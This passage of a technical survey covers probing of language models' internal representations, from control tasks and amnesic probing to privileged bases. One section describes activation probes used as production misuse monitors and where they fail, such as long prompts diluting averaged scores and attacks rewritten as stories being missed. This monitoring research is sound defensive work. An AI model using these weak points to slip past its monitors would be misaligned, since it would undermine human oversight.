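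A probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. In *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), a linear probe on BERT's vectors reached 93.5% for named entities (such as people and places), where guessing would give 86.1%. It reached 76.0% for grammatical relations, where guessing would give 11.4%. The result for relations is more impressive because the improvement over guessing is much larger.

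### Grammar in attention heads

Probes can also take other internal values as input. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, probed attention heads. The BERT model they used has 144 of them, 12 in each of 12 layers. For word $i$, a head gives every word $j$ in the text a weight

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l)},$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors that the head computes from the two words. The head's output for word $i$ is an average over all the words, with these weights.

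Clark and colleagues first used each head as a classifier without any further training. If a head gave *cat* the most weight when processing *the*, they counted this as a prediction that the two words are linked in the sentence's grammatical tree. They checked these predictions on newspaper sentences with annotated trees and compared each head with the best fixed rule, such as always choosing the next word.

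| Relation | Best head (%) | Best fixed rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |
| Determiner and noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Verb and direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Verb and subject | 58.5 | 45.5 |

No single head handles all grammatical relations, but several specialise in particular ones. Picking the best of 144 heads for each relation inflates their scores slightly, but hardly enough to explain the 47-point gap for direct objects.

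To see how much grammar the heads contain together, Clark and colleagues trained a probe that combines them. It gives the probability that word $i$ is the parent of word $j$, the word that $j$ depends on, as

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\,\alpha^k_{ij} + u_k\,\alpha^k_{ji}\Big),$$

where $\alpha^k_{ij}$ is the weight that head $k$ gives from $i$ to $j$. The probe has only 288 numbers to learn, and it found the right parent for 61% of words. In a second version, the weights $w_k$ and $u_k$ depend on the GloVe vectors of the two words, so that the head for determiners can count for more when one of the words is *the*. This version reached 77%.

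A network given only the GloVe vectors and the distance between the words scored 58%. The second probe scored 30% on a copy of BERT with random weights everywhere except the word and position embeddings. The trained attention patterns must therefore contain grammatical information beyond what the words and their order supply.

The results show which attention heads link which words. They don't show where in a vector BERT stores a word's grammatical role, because neither formula uses the vector's coordinates. Finding that out takes a probe on the vectors themselves, such as the structural probe or its orthogonal version.

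A large attention weight may also have little effect on the model's output. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of all attention went to the marker that separates two texts, but from layer 5 onwards, small changes in that attention barely affected the output. Clark and colleagues suspect that a head attends to the marker when its function doesn't apply, for example when the head for direct objects processes a word that isn't a noun.

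### Probes that memorise

In the example with *run* and *walk*, each word occurs as both noun and verb, so recognising the word doesn't reveal its part of speech. But in real text, most words each keep one part of speech nearly all the time. A probe that can identify the word from its vector can memorise a tag for each word, and its accuracy then shows little about whether the model has learned grammar.

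Hewitt and Liang measured this with control tasks. They gave each distinct word a random tag from the real task's 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict these tags only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a contextual model from 2018. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network with one hidden layer.

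| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger network gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the meaningless one. Cutting it to 10 hidden units hardly reduced its accuracy on the real task, so most of its capacity was unnecessary. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is the most popular way to restrain such probes, but it didn't reliably help.

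Memorising was even easier when the task was to find a word's parent. In the control version, a random choice made once per word determines whether that word always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The MLP scored 93.0% on this control task and 92.3% on real grammar.

Even so, the MLP found some real information that the linear probe missed. It was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like *rental equipment*. But it often tagged *Systems* in *Environmental Systems Co.* as a plural name, perhaps because it combined separate signs of "plural" and "name" into a category that the model itself may not represent.

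Layers can rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses this.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives a reason to doubt this. Its method, which gets the labels by prompting the model instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74.5% on random tags and 94.3% on real ones. Judged by selectivity, it appeared to be the least trustworthy probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper suggested otherwise. Random tags are supposed to measure only what the probe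 has learned by itself, but the vectors contain the word's identity, so part of the score on random tags comes from the vectors.

### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the vectors $x_i$ but only Alice has the labels $y_i$, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. With a probe that both of them know, this takes

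$$-\sum_i \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

bits. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.5 costs one bit, and one with a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.014.

Bob doesn't have the trained probe, though, so the total must include the cost of the probe. One way to include it is to send the probe's weights, with less precision where precision matters less. In the other, called the online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on these labels and use it for the next block, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue. Let $K$ be the number of possible labels, $n_1$ the number of examples in the first block, and $q_s$ the probe trained on everything sent before block $B_s$. With $S$ blocks, the cost in bits is

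$$n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S}\,\sum_{i \in B_s} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_s(y_i \mid x_i)}.$$

When a probe can learn a pattern from few examples, the labels in later blocks take few bits to encode. Random tags still take many bits, because no rule predicts the tag of a new word.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's task, using an MLP with two hidden layers. On ELMo's input layer, which ignores context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But when the message included the probe's weights, the random tags took 267 kilobits to send and the real ones 163. On the first contextual layer, the random tags took 470 kilobits and the real ones 85. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy on the input layer was misleading in eight, while the bit count was right in all ten.

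The first of the two codes also removes units that the probe doesn't need. Probes for the real task kept between 33 and 75 units in each hidden layer, while probes for random tags kept between 137 and 481.

The two remedies, code length and selectivity, can rank a model's layers differently. By code length, parts of speech are easier to read from ELMo's first layer than from its second (85 kilobits against 103), but selectivity was higher for the second. Code length measures how hard the property is to read by any method, including recognising the word, whereas selectivity penalises reading it that way.

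### Information that the model doesn't use

A property can be easy to read from a vector even if nothing later in the model depends on it. To test whether BERT uses a property, Elazar and colleagues removed it from the model's last-layer vectors and passed the edited vectors to the part of the model that predicts words. They call this amnesic probing.

They removed properties with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the repeated removal that Shauli Ravfogel's group had used for gender. Deleting a single direction $w$ of length 1 changes each vector $h$ to

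$$h - (w \cdot h)\,w.$$

INLP deletes the directions that one linear classifier after another relies on, until none does better than guessing the commonest label.

Any large edit can damage a model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. They count a property as used only if removing it does more harm than removing the random directions. In this experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any edit was 94%.

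Removing information about coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) reduced BERT's word-prediction accuracy to 61.9%, while removing random directions left it at 89.7%. A probe could detect where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information slightly raised BERT's accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last.

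Across six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.09) with the damage from removing each property. Six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general, but the phrase boundaries are enough to show that a good probing score doesn't mean the model uses the property.

INLP removes a lot from the vectors, which weakens the experiment. To erase grammatical relations, it removed 738 directions from vectors with 768 dimensions. Even for phrase beginnings, which have just two classes, it removed 36, although removing one direction is enough to make two class averages coincide. With the word hidden, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 4.7% after removing grammatical relations and also 4.7% after removing random directions. By the experiment's rule, this gives no evidence that BERT uses these relations to guess a hidden word.

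Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with more economical methods. Mean projection deletes one direction per class, the difference between the average of that class and the average of all the others. *LEACE* also works from class averages, with the formula

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu),$$

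where $\mu$ is the average vector, $W$ whitens the vectors, $P$ keeps only the directions in which the whitened class averages differ, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. The table shows how accurately BERT predicted visible words after each edit.

| Edit | Grammatical relations (%) | Fine parts of speech (%) | Coarse parts of speech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| INLP, original experiment | 7.1 | 12.3 | 61.9 |
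| Equally many random directions | 12.3 | 56.5 | 89.7 |
| INLP, repeated | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Equally many random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| Equally many random directions | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| Equally many random directions | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated INLP, removing random directions reduced BERT's accuracy more than removing the targeted ones in two of three cases. With mean projection and LEACE, removing random directions had almost no effect, so the losses from removing the targeted ones are good evidence that BERT uses all three properties. These losses also show that the original experiment greatly exaggerated how much BERT uses them. Most of the loss was on function words such as determiners and conjunctions, while accuracy on verbs didn't fall.

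Erasing a property can still remove information correlated with it, such as a word's position in the sentence. To check for this, both groups gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its last step. Accuracy then rose to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, and to 87% after INLP removed grammatical relations. This check is lenient because adding labels and retraining improved even the unedited model by 3 to 4 points in the original experiment.

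The economical methods don't erase everything either. Linear probes still identified 14.3% of grammatical relations after either edit, compared with 11.4% for guessing. LEACE's guarantee covers only a classifier's average loss, for the usual convex losses. He and colleagues point out that a linear score may still rank members of one group above members of another more often than chance, even when the two groups have the same average vector.

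### Scores that come from the dataset

Control tasks with random tags deal with one shortcut, recognising the word, but a dataset may offer others. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) looked for them in a common type of study that uses word embeddings to predict what people know about things. In these studies, researchers take lists of properties that people gave for hundreds of concepts, train a regression or a small network to predict the lists from the embeddings, and treat a good score as a sign that the embeddings contain this knowledge.

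Abdelhalim and colleagues did this with BERT's input embeddings and three datasets. For McRae and Buchanan, the score combines how many of ten predicted properties are correct with how many of the correct properties were predicted. For Binder, which contains ratings, the score is a correlation. The ceiling is the score for predicting the lists from themselves.

| Dataset | Real properties | Ceiling | Shuffled properties | Ceiling when shuffled | Random numbers |
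|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

They write that the shuffled lists scored nearly as well as the real ones, but in their own figures the shuffled lists reached only 33% to 41% of the real scores. That is still far above the scores for random numbers, even though the shuffled lists contain no true information about the concepts. The method probably gains points by predicting whatever is common in the dataset. A score of 0.25 on McRae should therefore be compared with the shuffled lists' 0.10, not with zero.

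In another test, they replaced each concept's category (such as *animal* for a dog) with a random one, and the McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They conclude that the method is insensitive to meaning. But all the other properties stayed correct, so the score should fall only slightly if categories make up a small part of each list.

Abdelhalim and colleagues also criticise attention-based explanations like those of Clark and colleagues. They found that in the middle layers, the vector at a word's position no longer resembled that word's original embedding. They also found that attention maps still looked grammatical after they shuffled the embeddings. They give no figures for either finding. The second finding doesn't undo Clark and colleagues' results, which relied on annotated trees and numerical baselines rather than on how the maps looked. The first finding makes it less certain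 that a head in layer 8 connects two words rather than two mixtures of words.

A control can also test for a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into a run without that reasoning. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. It therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and label but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The average lead was 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

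### Why linear probes work at all

Language models apply many nonlinear steps, so it is surprising that a linear probe can read so much from them. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, attribute this to the architecture. The final layer, which turns a vector into scores for the next word, is a matrix multiplication, and so is the step by which an attention head copies information from one position to another. If such a step reads a feature from the vector $h(c)$ in context $c$ as $w \cdot h(c)$, then any two contexts with the same value of the feature satisfy

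$$w \cdot \big(h(c_1) - h(c_2)\big) = 0.$$

Their vectors can differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$. The component relevant to the feature therefore lies along the same direction in every context, and a linear probe can find it.

The theorem assumes that a linear step can read the feature, which is most of what a critic would want proved. It doesn't show that sentiment or deception can be read this way. Saurez and colleagues also note that the theorem may not hold for features that determine where an attention head attends, because that calculation is nonlinear.

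Their experiment with a small model is more informative. They trained it to divide numbers modulo 97 but gave it a nonlinear output network instead of the usual matrix. That matrix is itself a linear probe, so with it a linear probe would have been sure to succeed whenever the model did. The nonlinear network was right about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same vectors was right only about 20% of the time. So the failure of a linear probe doesn't show that the information is absent. In some runs the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and then the linear probe succeeded too.

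They also built a probe that can't memorise its task because it isn't trained. To classify descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower", they ran the names of five countries through the model, subtracted the average of the five vectors from each, and used the results as directions. The probe assigns a description to the country on whose direction it has the highest value. On LLaMA3-8B, it correctly classified 83% of descriptions of countries and 84% of descriptions of animal classes, but only 52% of sentences expressing one of six emotions.

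These figures are for the attention head that did best on each task, and choosing that head requires labelled examples. Picking the best of hundreds of heads inflates the scores, but probably not enough to explain the 83% for countries, where guessing would give 20%. In the much smaller GPT-2, the best head reached only 38% for countries.

### Probes as monitors

AI companies use probes to detect dangerous requests while a model is running. The probe uses vectors that the model has to compute anyway, so it takes far less compute than having a second language model read the text. For this purpose it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information the probe detects. But the probe has to work on requests unlike those in its training data, from users who may be trying to evade it.

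Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the development of probes that Google now uses in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest averages a linear score over all $n$ tokens of a prompt and raises an alarm if

$$\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j + b\Big) > \tau,$$

where the threshold $\tau$ sets the balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

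Averaging the token scores fails on long prompts. If 100 tokens of an attack score 5 each, and 899,900 tokens of harmless code score −1 each, the average is −0.999, almost the same as without the attack. Taking the highest score finds the attack, but a single odd passage in a long harmless prompt can then cause a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues selected a version that computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages.

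| Classifier | False alarms, long harmless prompts (%) | Missed attacks in long prompts (%) | Missed attacks rewritten as stories (%) | Weighted error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5 | 99.1 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6 | 1.7 | 14.2 | 8.63 |
| Selected probe | 1.2 | 3.0 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.7 | 6.1 | 20.7 | 2.04 |

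The weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the best probe trained only on short prompts had an error of 2.50%, worse than both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%), although they write in one place that a probe beat all the language models. But the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. A combination that used the probe's answer when the probe was confident, and passed the other 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a lower error than either alone, but the uncertainty was large.

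Anthropic tested a similar combination in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), where a linear probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 selects which conversations go to a second classifier. The probe resisted attacks about as well as small language models used as separate classifiers, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The probe also shared fewer mistakes with the separate classifiers than they shared with each other, so combining it with them is useful.

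A probe can beat a general language model when it has enough training data for its task. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on over a million labelled passages from long sessions in which AI agents used software tools. The probe is nonlinear and keeps a running memory of the session. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for the language model Kimi K3 reading the text. Running the probe on a separate processor reduced the monitored model's output speed by 0.6%.

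The advantage disappeared on single requests outside a session. There the probe detected 78.7% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 detected 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. At low false-alarm rates, all three language models that Alfano and colleagues tested did better than the probe.

They labelled each passage separately because most earlier work had labelled whole turns or conversations. A probe trained on such labels can learn that a session contains something harmful without learning where, and may then flag the model's refusal to help. Probes trained on whole-session labels were better at identifying harmful sessions but worse at finding the harmful passages. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) likewise cites a detector that scored a nearly perfect 0.998 but may not have been identifying malicious content.

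Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against their model. With the probe, the share of attacks that succeeded without raising an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attacker had received no feedback from the probe and so couldn't adapt to it. They haven't yet tested whether the probe would catch a model that was itself trying to avoid detection.

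## Finding what individual dimensions encode

A probe can serve as an alarm even if nobody knows which dimensions it relies on. To find out what individual dimensions encode, researchers examine the probe's weights. A linear probe has one weight for each pair of dimension and label, and a large weight suggests that the dimension carries information about the label.

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, turned this into a method called linguistic correlation analysis. They applied it to translation models and language models built as LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The part of each translation model that reads the source sentence had about 2,000 neurons. They ran 20,000 sentences through the models and trained a probe to predict each word's tag, such as its part of speech, by minimising

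$$-\sum_i \log p(l_i \mid z_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_j |\theta_j| \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2.$$

Here $z_i$ holds the neurons' values for word $i$, $l_i$ is the word's tag, and the $\theta_j$ are the probe's weights. The L1 term pushes most weights to zero, so the probe uses only a few neurons. But if two neurons carry almost the same information, L1 tends to keep the slightly better one and drop the other.

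The squared term counteracts this. Suppose the probe needs a total weight of 2 on two such neurons. The L1 penalty is 2 whether the weights are 2 and 0 or 1 and 1, while the squared penalty is 4 for the uneven split and 2 for the even one. The combination, called an elastic net, can therefore find both single neurons and groups. Dalvi and colleagues set both constants to 0.00001, which lowered accuracy on English parts of speech from 94.0% to 93.4%.

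They then sorted the neurons by the absolute size of their weights. To check the ranking, they kept only the top or bottom 10% of neurons. They first set the other neurons to zero in the trained probe, then trained a new probe on the kept neurons alone.

| Accuracy (%) | Each word's commonest tag | All neurons | Top 10%, rest zero | Bottom 10%, rest zero | Top 10%, new probe | Bottom 10%, new probe |
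|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English parts of speech, translation | 91.6 | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| English parts of speech, language model | 91.6 | 92.9 | 54.2 | 18.4 | 85.8 | 62.4 |
| English semantic tags, translation | 84.2 | 90.1 | 51.5 | 16.3 | 85.6 | 73.4 |
| German parts of speech, translation | 89.3 | 93.6 | 65.9 | 15.7 | 91.4 | 77.1 |
| German parts of speech, language model | 89.3 | 92.3 | 39.7 | 16.7 | 87.2 | 41.7 |

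Setting neurons to zero is a weak test of the ranking, because a probe that loses its most heavily weighted inputs is bound to fail. Training new probes on subsets of the neurons is more informative. Probes trained on the top neurons always beat those trained on the bottom ones, so the ranking has some merit. But in the translation models, even probes trained on the lowest-ranked tenth reach 73% to 81% accuracy, so the information is concentrated in the top neurons but not confined to them.

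The probes also gain little accuracy over guessing from the word alone. Giving each English word its most common tag is right 91.6% of the time, only 1.9 points below the translation model's probe. On French word forms, the translation model's probe scored 88.0%, below the 89.5% for the most common tag. Many of the top neurons may therefore help the probe recognise words, the shortcut that control tasks measure.

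Some properties needed far fewer neurons than others. Dalvi and colleagues counted how many of the top neurons it took to reach 25% of the weight for a label. Nouns, verbs and adjectives each took several dozen, the end of a sentence fewer than ten, and the months of the year only a couple. The ten words that most activated one neuron were nine months and *presidential*. Closed classes like this have few members, so a neuron can cover them by responding to a handful of words, which is easier than representing a grammatical category. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found the same contrast in transformers, where many neurons encoded verbs and few encoded interjections.

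### Neurons that recur in other models

Labels restrict the search to properties that someone has annotated. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, avoided labels by assuming that anything important will emerge in several separately trained models. They trained 18 LSTMs with 500 neurons in the top layer. Fifteen translated English into one of five languages, and three merely copied it. The score of neuron $i$ in model $m$ is its strongest correlation with any neuron of any other model:

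$$\mathrm{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\; m' \ne m} \big|\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})\big|.$$

Setting the top 50 neurons to zero lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. Doing the same to the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 to 3 points. Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons by a similar score and compared that ranking with their probe-based one. Removing the neurons that best predicted grammatical or semantic tags hurt translation less than removing those that recurred across models.

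Many of the recurring neurons had simple functions. In an English–Spanish model, a word's position in the sentence explained 92% of the variance of one neuron, and the word itself explained 94% of the variance of another. Some neurons were more specialised, with high values inside parentheses or opposite signs for past and present tense. The tense neuron in one English–Arabic model correlated with neurons in the other translation models, at up to 0.69, but only weakly with neurons in the models that copied English.

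Bau and colleagues also changed neurons to test whether the translation would change as predicted. Setting the most predictive tense neuron to a value typical of the other tense, or beyond it, turned past into present in 67% of cases and present into past in 49%. Number was harder to change (37% with five neurons), and gender was harder still (21%). For tense, this is better evidence of what the neuron encodes than a probe's weight, because changing the neuron changed the output as predicted.

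Matching neurons one to one would not work if each model's axes were random, as fastText's roughly are. But directions gave a more compact description than single neurons. When Bau and colleagues searched for shared directions instead of shared neurons, removing just five directions lowered the BLEU score by 15 points.

### Choosing dimensions as a set

Sorting neurons by weight can mislead, because a neuron whose values vary ten times less than another's needs a weight ten times larger to have the same effect, and so looks more important. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, instead looked for the set of dimensions that together predict a property best. They started with the best single dimension and kept adding whichever one helped most. With an ordinary probe, picking 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions this way would mean training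 more than 37,000 probes.

Their solution is a probe that needs training only once. For each value $v$ of a property, such as past tense, they fit a normal distribution with average $\mu_v$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$ to the vectors of all words with that value. For a set $C$ of dimensions, Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(v \mid h_C) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(h_C;\, \mu_{v,C}, \Sigma_{v,C})}{\sum_{v'} p(v')\,\mathcal{N}(h_C;\, \mu_{v',C}, \Sigma_{v',C})}.$$

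The subscript $C$ means keeping only the entries of $\mu_v$, and the rows and columns of $\Sigma_v$, that belong to the chosen dimensions. Testing a new set of dimensions therefore requires no further training.

Across 36 languages, about 10 dimensions of fastText and 35 of BERT's last layer held most of the available information about a grammatical property. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues conclude that fastText concentrates this information more. Two dimensions of fastText gave about twice as much information as two of BERT, but the gap had nearly closed at 50 dimensions. Relative to vector length, the two models are fairly similar, since 10 of fastText's 300 dimensions are 3.3% and 35 of BERT's 768 are 4.6%.

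Ten dimensions could be informative about grammar even if fastText does not reserve those axes for it. On random axes, the difference between the average past-tense and present-tense vectors would still have about 21% of its squared length in its ten largest coordinates out of 300, compared with 3.3% in ten average ones. That may be enough to tell the tenses apart if the two groups of words are well separated. Repeating the search on randomly rotated vectors would show whether the original axes do better than random ones.

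The method also works poorly on dimensions whose values aren't normally distributed, and adding such a dimension can make the probe worse. A later method, in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022), doesn't assume a normal distribution and trains one set of weights to work for all subsets of dimensions. It generally did better than Dalvi and colleagues' linear method.

### Good probes with bad rankings

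Researchers had usually judged a ranking of neurons by the accuracy of the probe that produced it. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) separated the quality of the ranking from the quality of the probe by testing each probe with the other probe's ranking, a random ranking, and reversed rankings. They did this for 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer in multilingual BERT.

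They added a ranking that needs no probe. If $q(z)$ is the average vector of all words with value $z$, a dimension's score is its entry in

$$r = \sum_{z, z'} |q(z) - q(z')|.$$

In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat a random one, which beat every reversed one, as expected. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random or even the worst dimensions than the linear probe did with its own best ones. In other cases the Gaussian probe failed, and the linear probe beat it even with low-ranked dimensions. The Gaussian probe was also less selective, so some of its success came from memorising words. With few dimensions, the linear probe did better using the Gaussian ranking than its own.

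Antverg and Belinkov then tested whether BERT uses the dimensions that the rankings favour. Setting dimensions to zero showed little. In layer 2, about 400 of the 768 could usually go without changing the output. BERT could see the words it had to predict, which made the task easy. So they shifted the chosen dimensions towards the average for another value, for example from masculine to feminine:

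$$h_k \leftarrow h_k + \alpha_k\big(q(z')_k - q(z)_k\big).$$

The factor $\alpha_k$ was as high as 8 for the top dimension. Shifting 50 dimensions of layer 2 changed the gender of 37% of Spanish words without otherwise changing the word, but setting the same 50 to zero changed none in this way. The probe-free ranking usually needed the fewest dimensions, often 30 to 60, and the Gaussian ranking did worst overall, although it did well in probing.

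They conclude that the probe-free ranking is better at finding dimensions that the model uses. But the editing test favours that ranking, which picks the dimensions where the averages differ most. The edit moves each dimension in proportion to that same difference, so it changes these dimensions the most. Still, the Gaussian ranking did well in probing and poorly in editing, which is a reason not to treat the two as equivalent.

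### What a rotation does to the rankings

Rotating the layer changes all of these rankings. Suppose a probe has the weights (3, 0), so that only the first dimension matters. After the vectors are rotated by 45°, the weights (2.12, 2.12) give the same predictions, but both dimensions now look equally important. Only the L1 penalty depends on the axes, so a linear probe without one is equally accurate before and after the rotation, and its accuracy gives no reason to look at single dimensions.

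The reason has to come from the network. Many networks apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, for example by replacing negative values with zero. This turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). On axes rotated by 45°, the same vector is (1.41, 0), which has no negative coordinates, so the function leaves it unchanged. The choice of axes therefore affects what the network computes, and researchers call such axes a privileged basis. LSTM neurons and the neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers both have one. For LSTM neurons, this fits Bau and colleagues' finding that they recur across models.

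Between those layers, a transformer passes information along in the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Layers do both through matrices, which can absorb any rotation, so in principle the stream's axes should be as arbitrary as word2vec's. BERT's layer outputs, whose dimensions Torroba Hennigen, Antverg and their colleagues ranked, belong to this stream. The structural probes described earlier also suggest that BERT's axes aren't special for grammar, because they worked much better when they could rotate the space first.

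In practice, the stream's axes are not completely arbitrary. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined a language model with a 1,280-dimensional stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the dimensions sometimes took extreme values. If the axes were random, each large feature would spread over all the dimensions, and the values within one vector would follow a bell curve, with a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

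Elhage and colleagues then ruled out two possible causes. The step that rescales each vector depends slightly on the axes, but the extreme values remained when they removed this dependence. Rotating the finished model hardly affected its predictions, so rounding errors weren't the cause either. They also trained models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. The extreme values moved to the axes on which the layers computed when all layers shared one rotation, and almost disappeared when each layer had a different one. Both models predicted text as well as the original.

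That left Adam, the usual training algorithm, as the most likely cause. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. If the first gradient is (3, 1), Adam moves both weights by the same amount. If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (3.16, 0), Adam moves only the first weight, so it takes a different path. Ordinary gradient descent follows the gradient in both cases.

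Later experiments support this explanation. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reproduced the extreme values in a small model and found no privileged basis after training with ordinary gradient descent. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam but made it estimate gradient sizes on rotated axes, which nearly eliminated the extreme values.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) reports the same effect inside attention heads. A head's scores depend only on the product of two weight matrices, just as word2vec's loss depends only on $WC^\top$. Singh trained copies of a transformer that started out differing only by a rotation between those matrices, so they initially computed the same function. The copies stayed equivalent under ordinary gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and the products ended up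 56% apart.

Adam seems to benefit from the usual axes too. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) rotated the whole space of a transformer's weights and found that Adam then trained the model less well. Elhage and colleagues saw no such drop in performance, perhaps because they rotated the vectors passed between layers and left the weights on their usual axes.

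However, a privileged axis doesn't have to stand for a concept. The extreme values show that some coordinates differ from random directions, but these values could come entirely from Adam scaling its steps separately for each coordinate. GloVe's standard training algorithm does this too, yet people could barely find the intruders on GloVe's raw dimensions.

Privileged axes make a practical difference when researchers trace a computation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for how Gemma-2-2B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Sets of feed-forward neurons were about a hundredth the size of similarly faithful sets of coordinates from the same layers' outputs, which lie on the residual stream's axes. The neurons were also competitive with SAE features.

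### Sparse probing

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, probed feed-forward neurons for this reason. They looked for over 100 properties in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, limiting each probe to at most $k$ neurons and varying $k$ from 256 down to 1. A probe with $k = 1$ tests whether a single neuron can detect a property. When $k$ is small, the probe has little capacity to memorise, and an exact algorithm can prove that no other set of neurons would do better.

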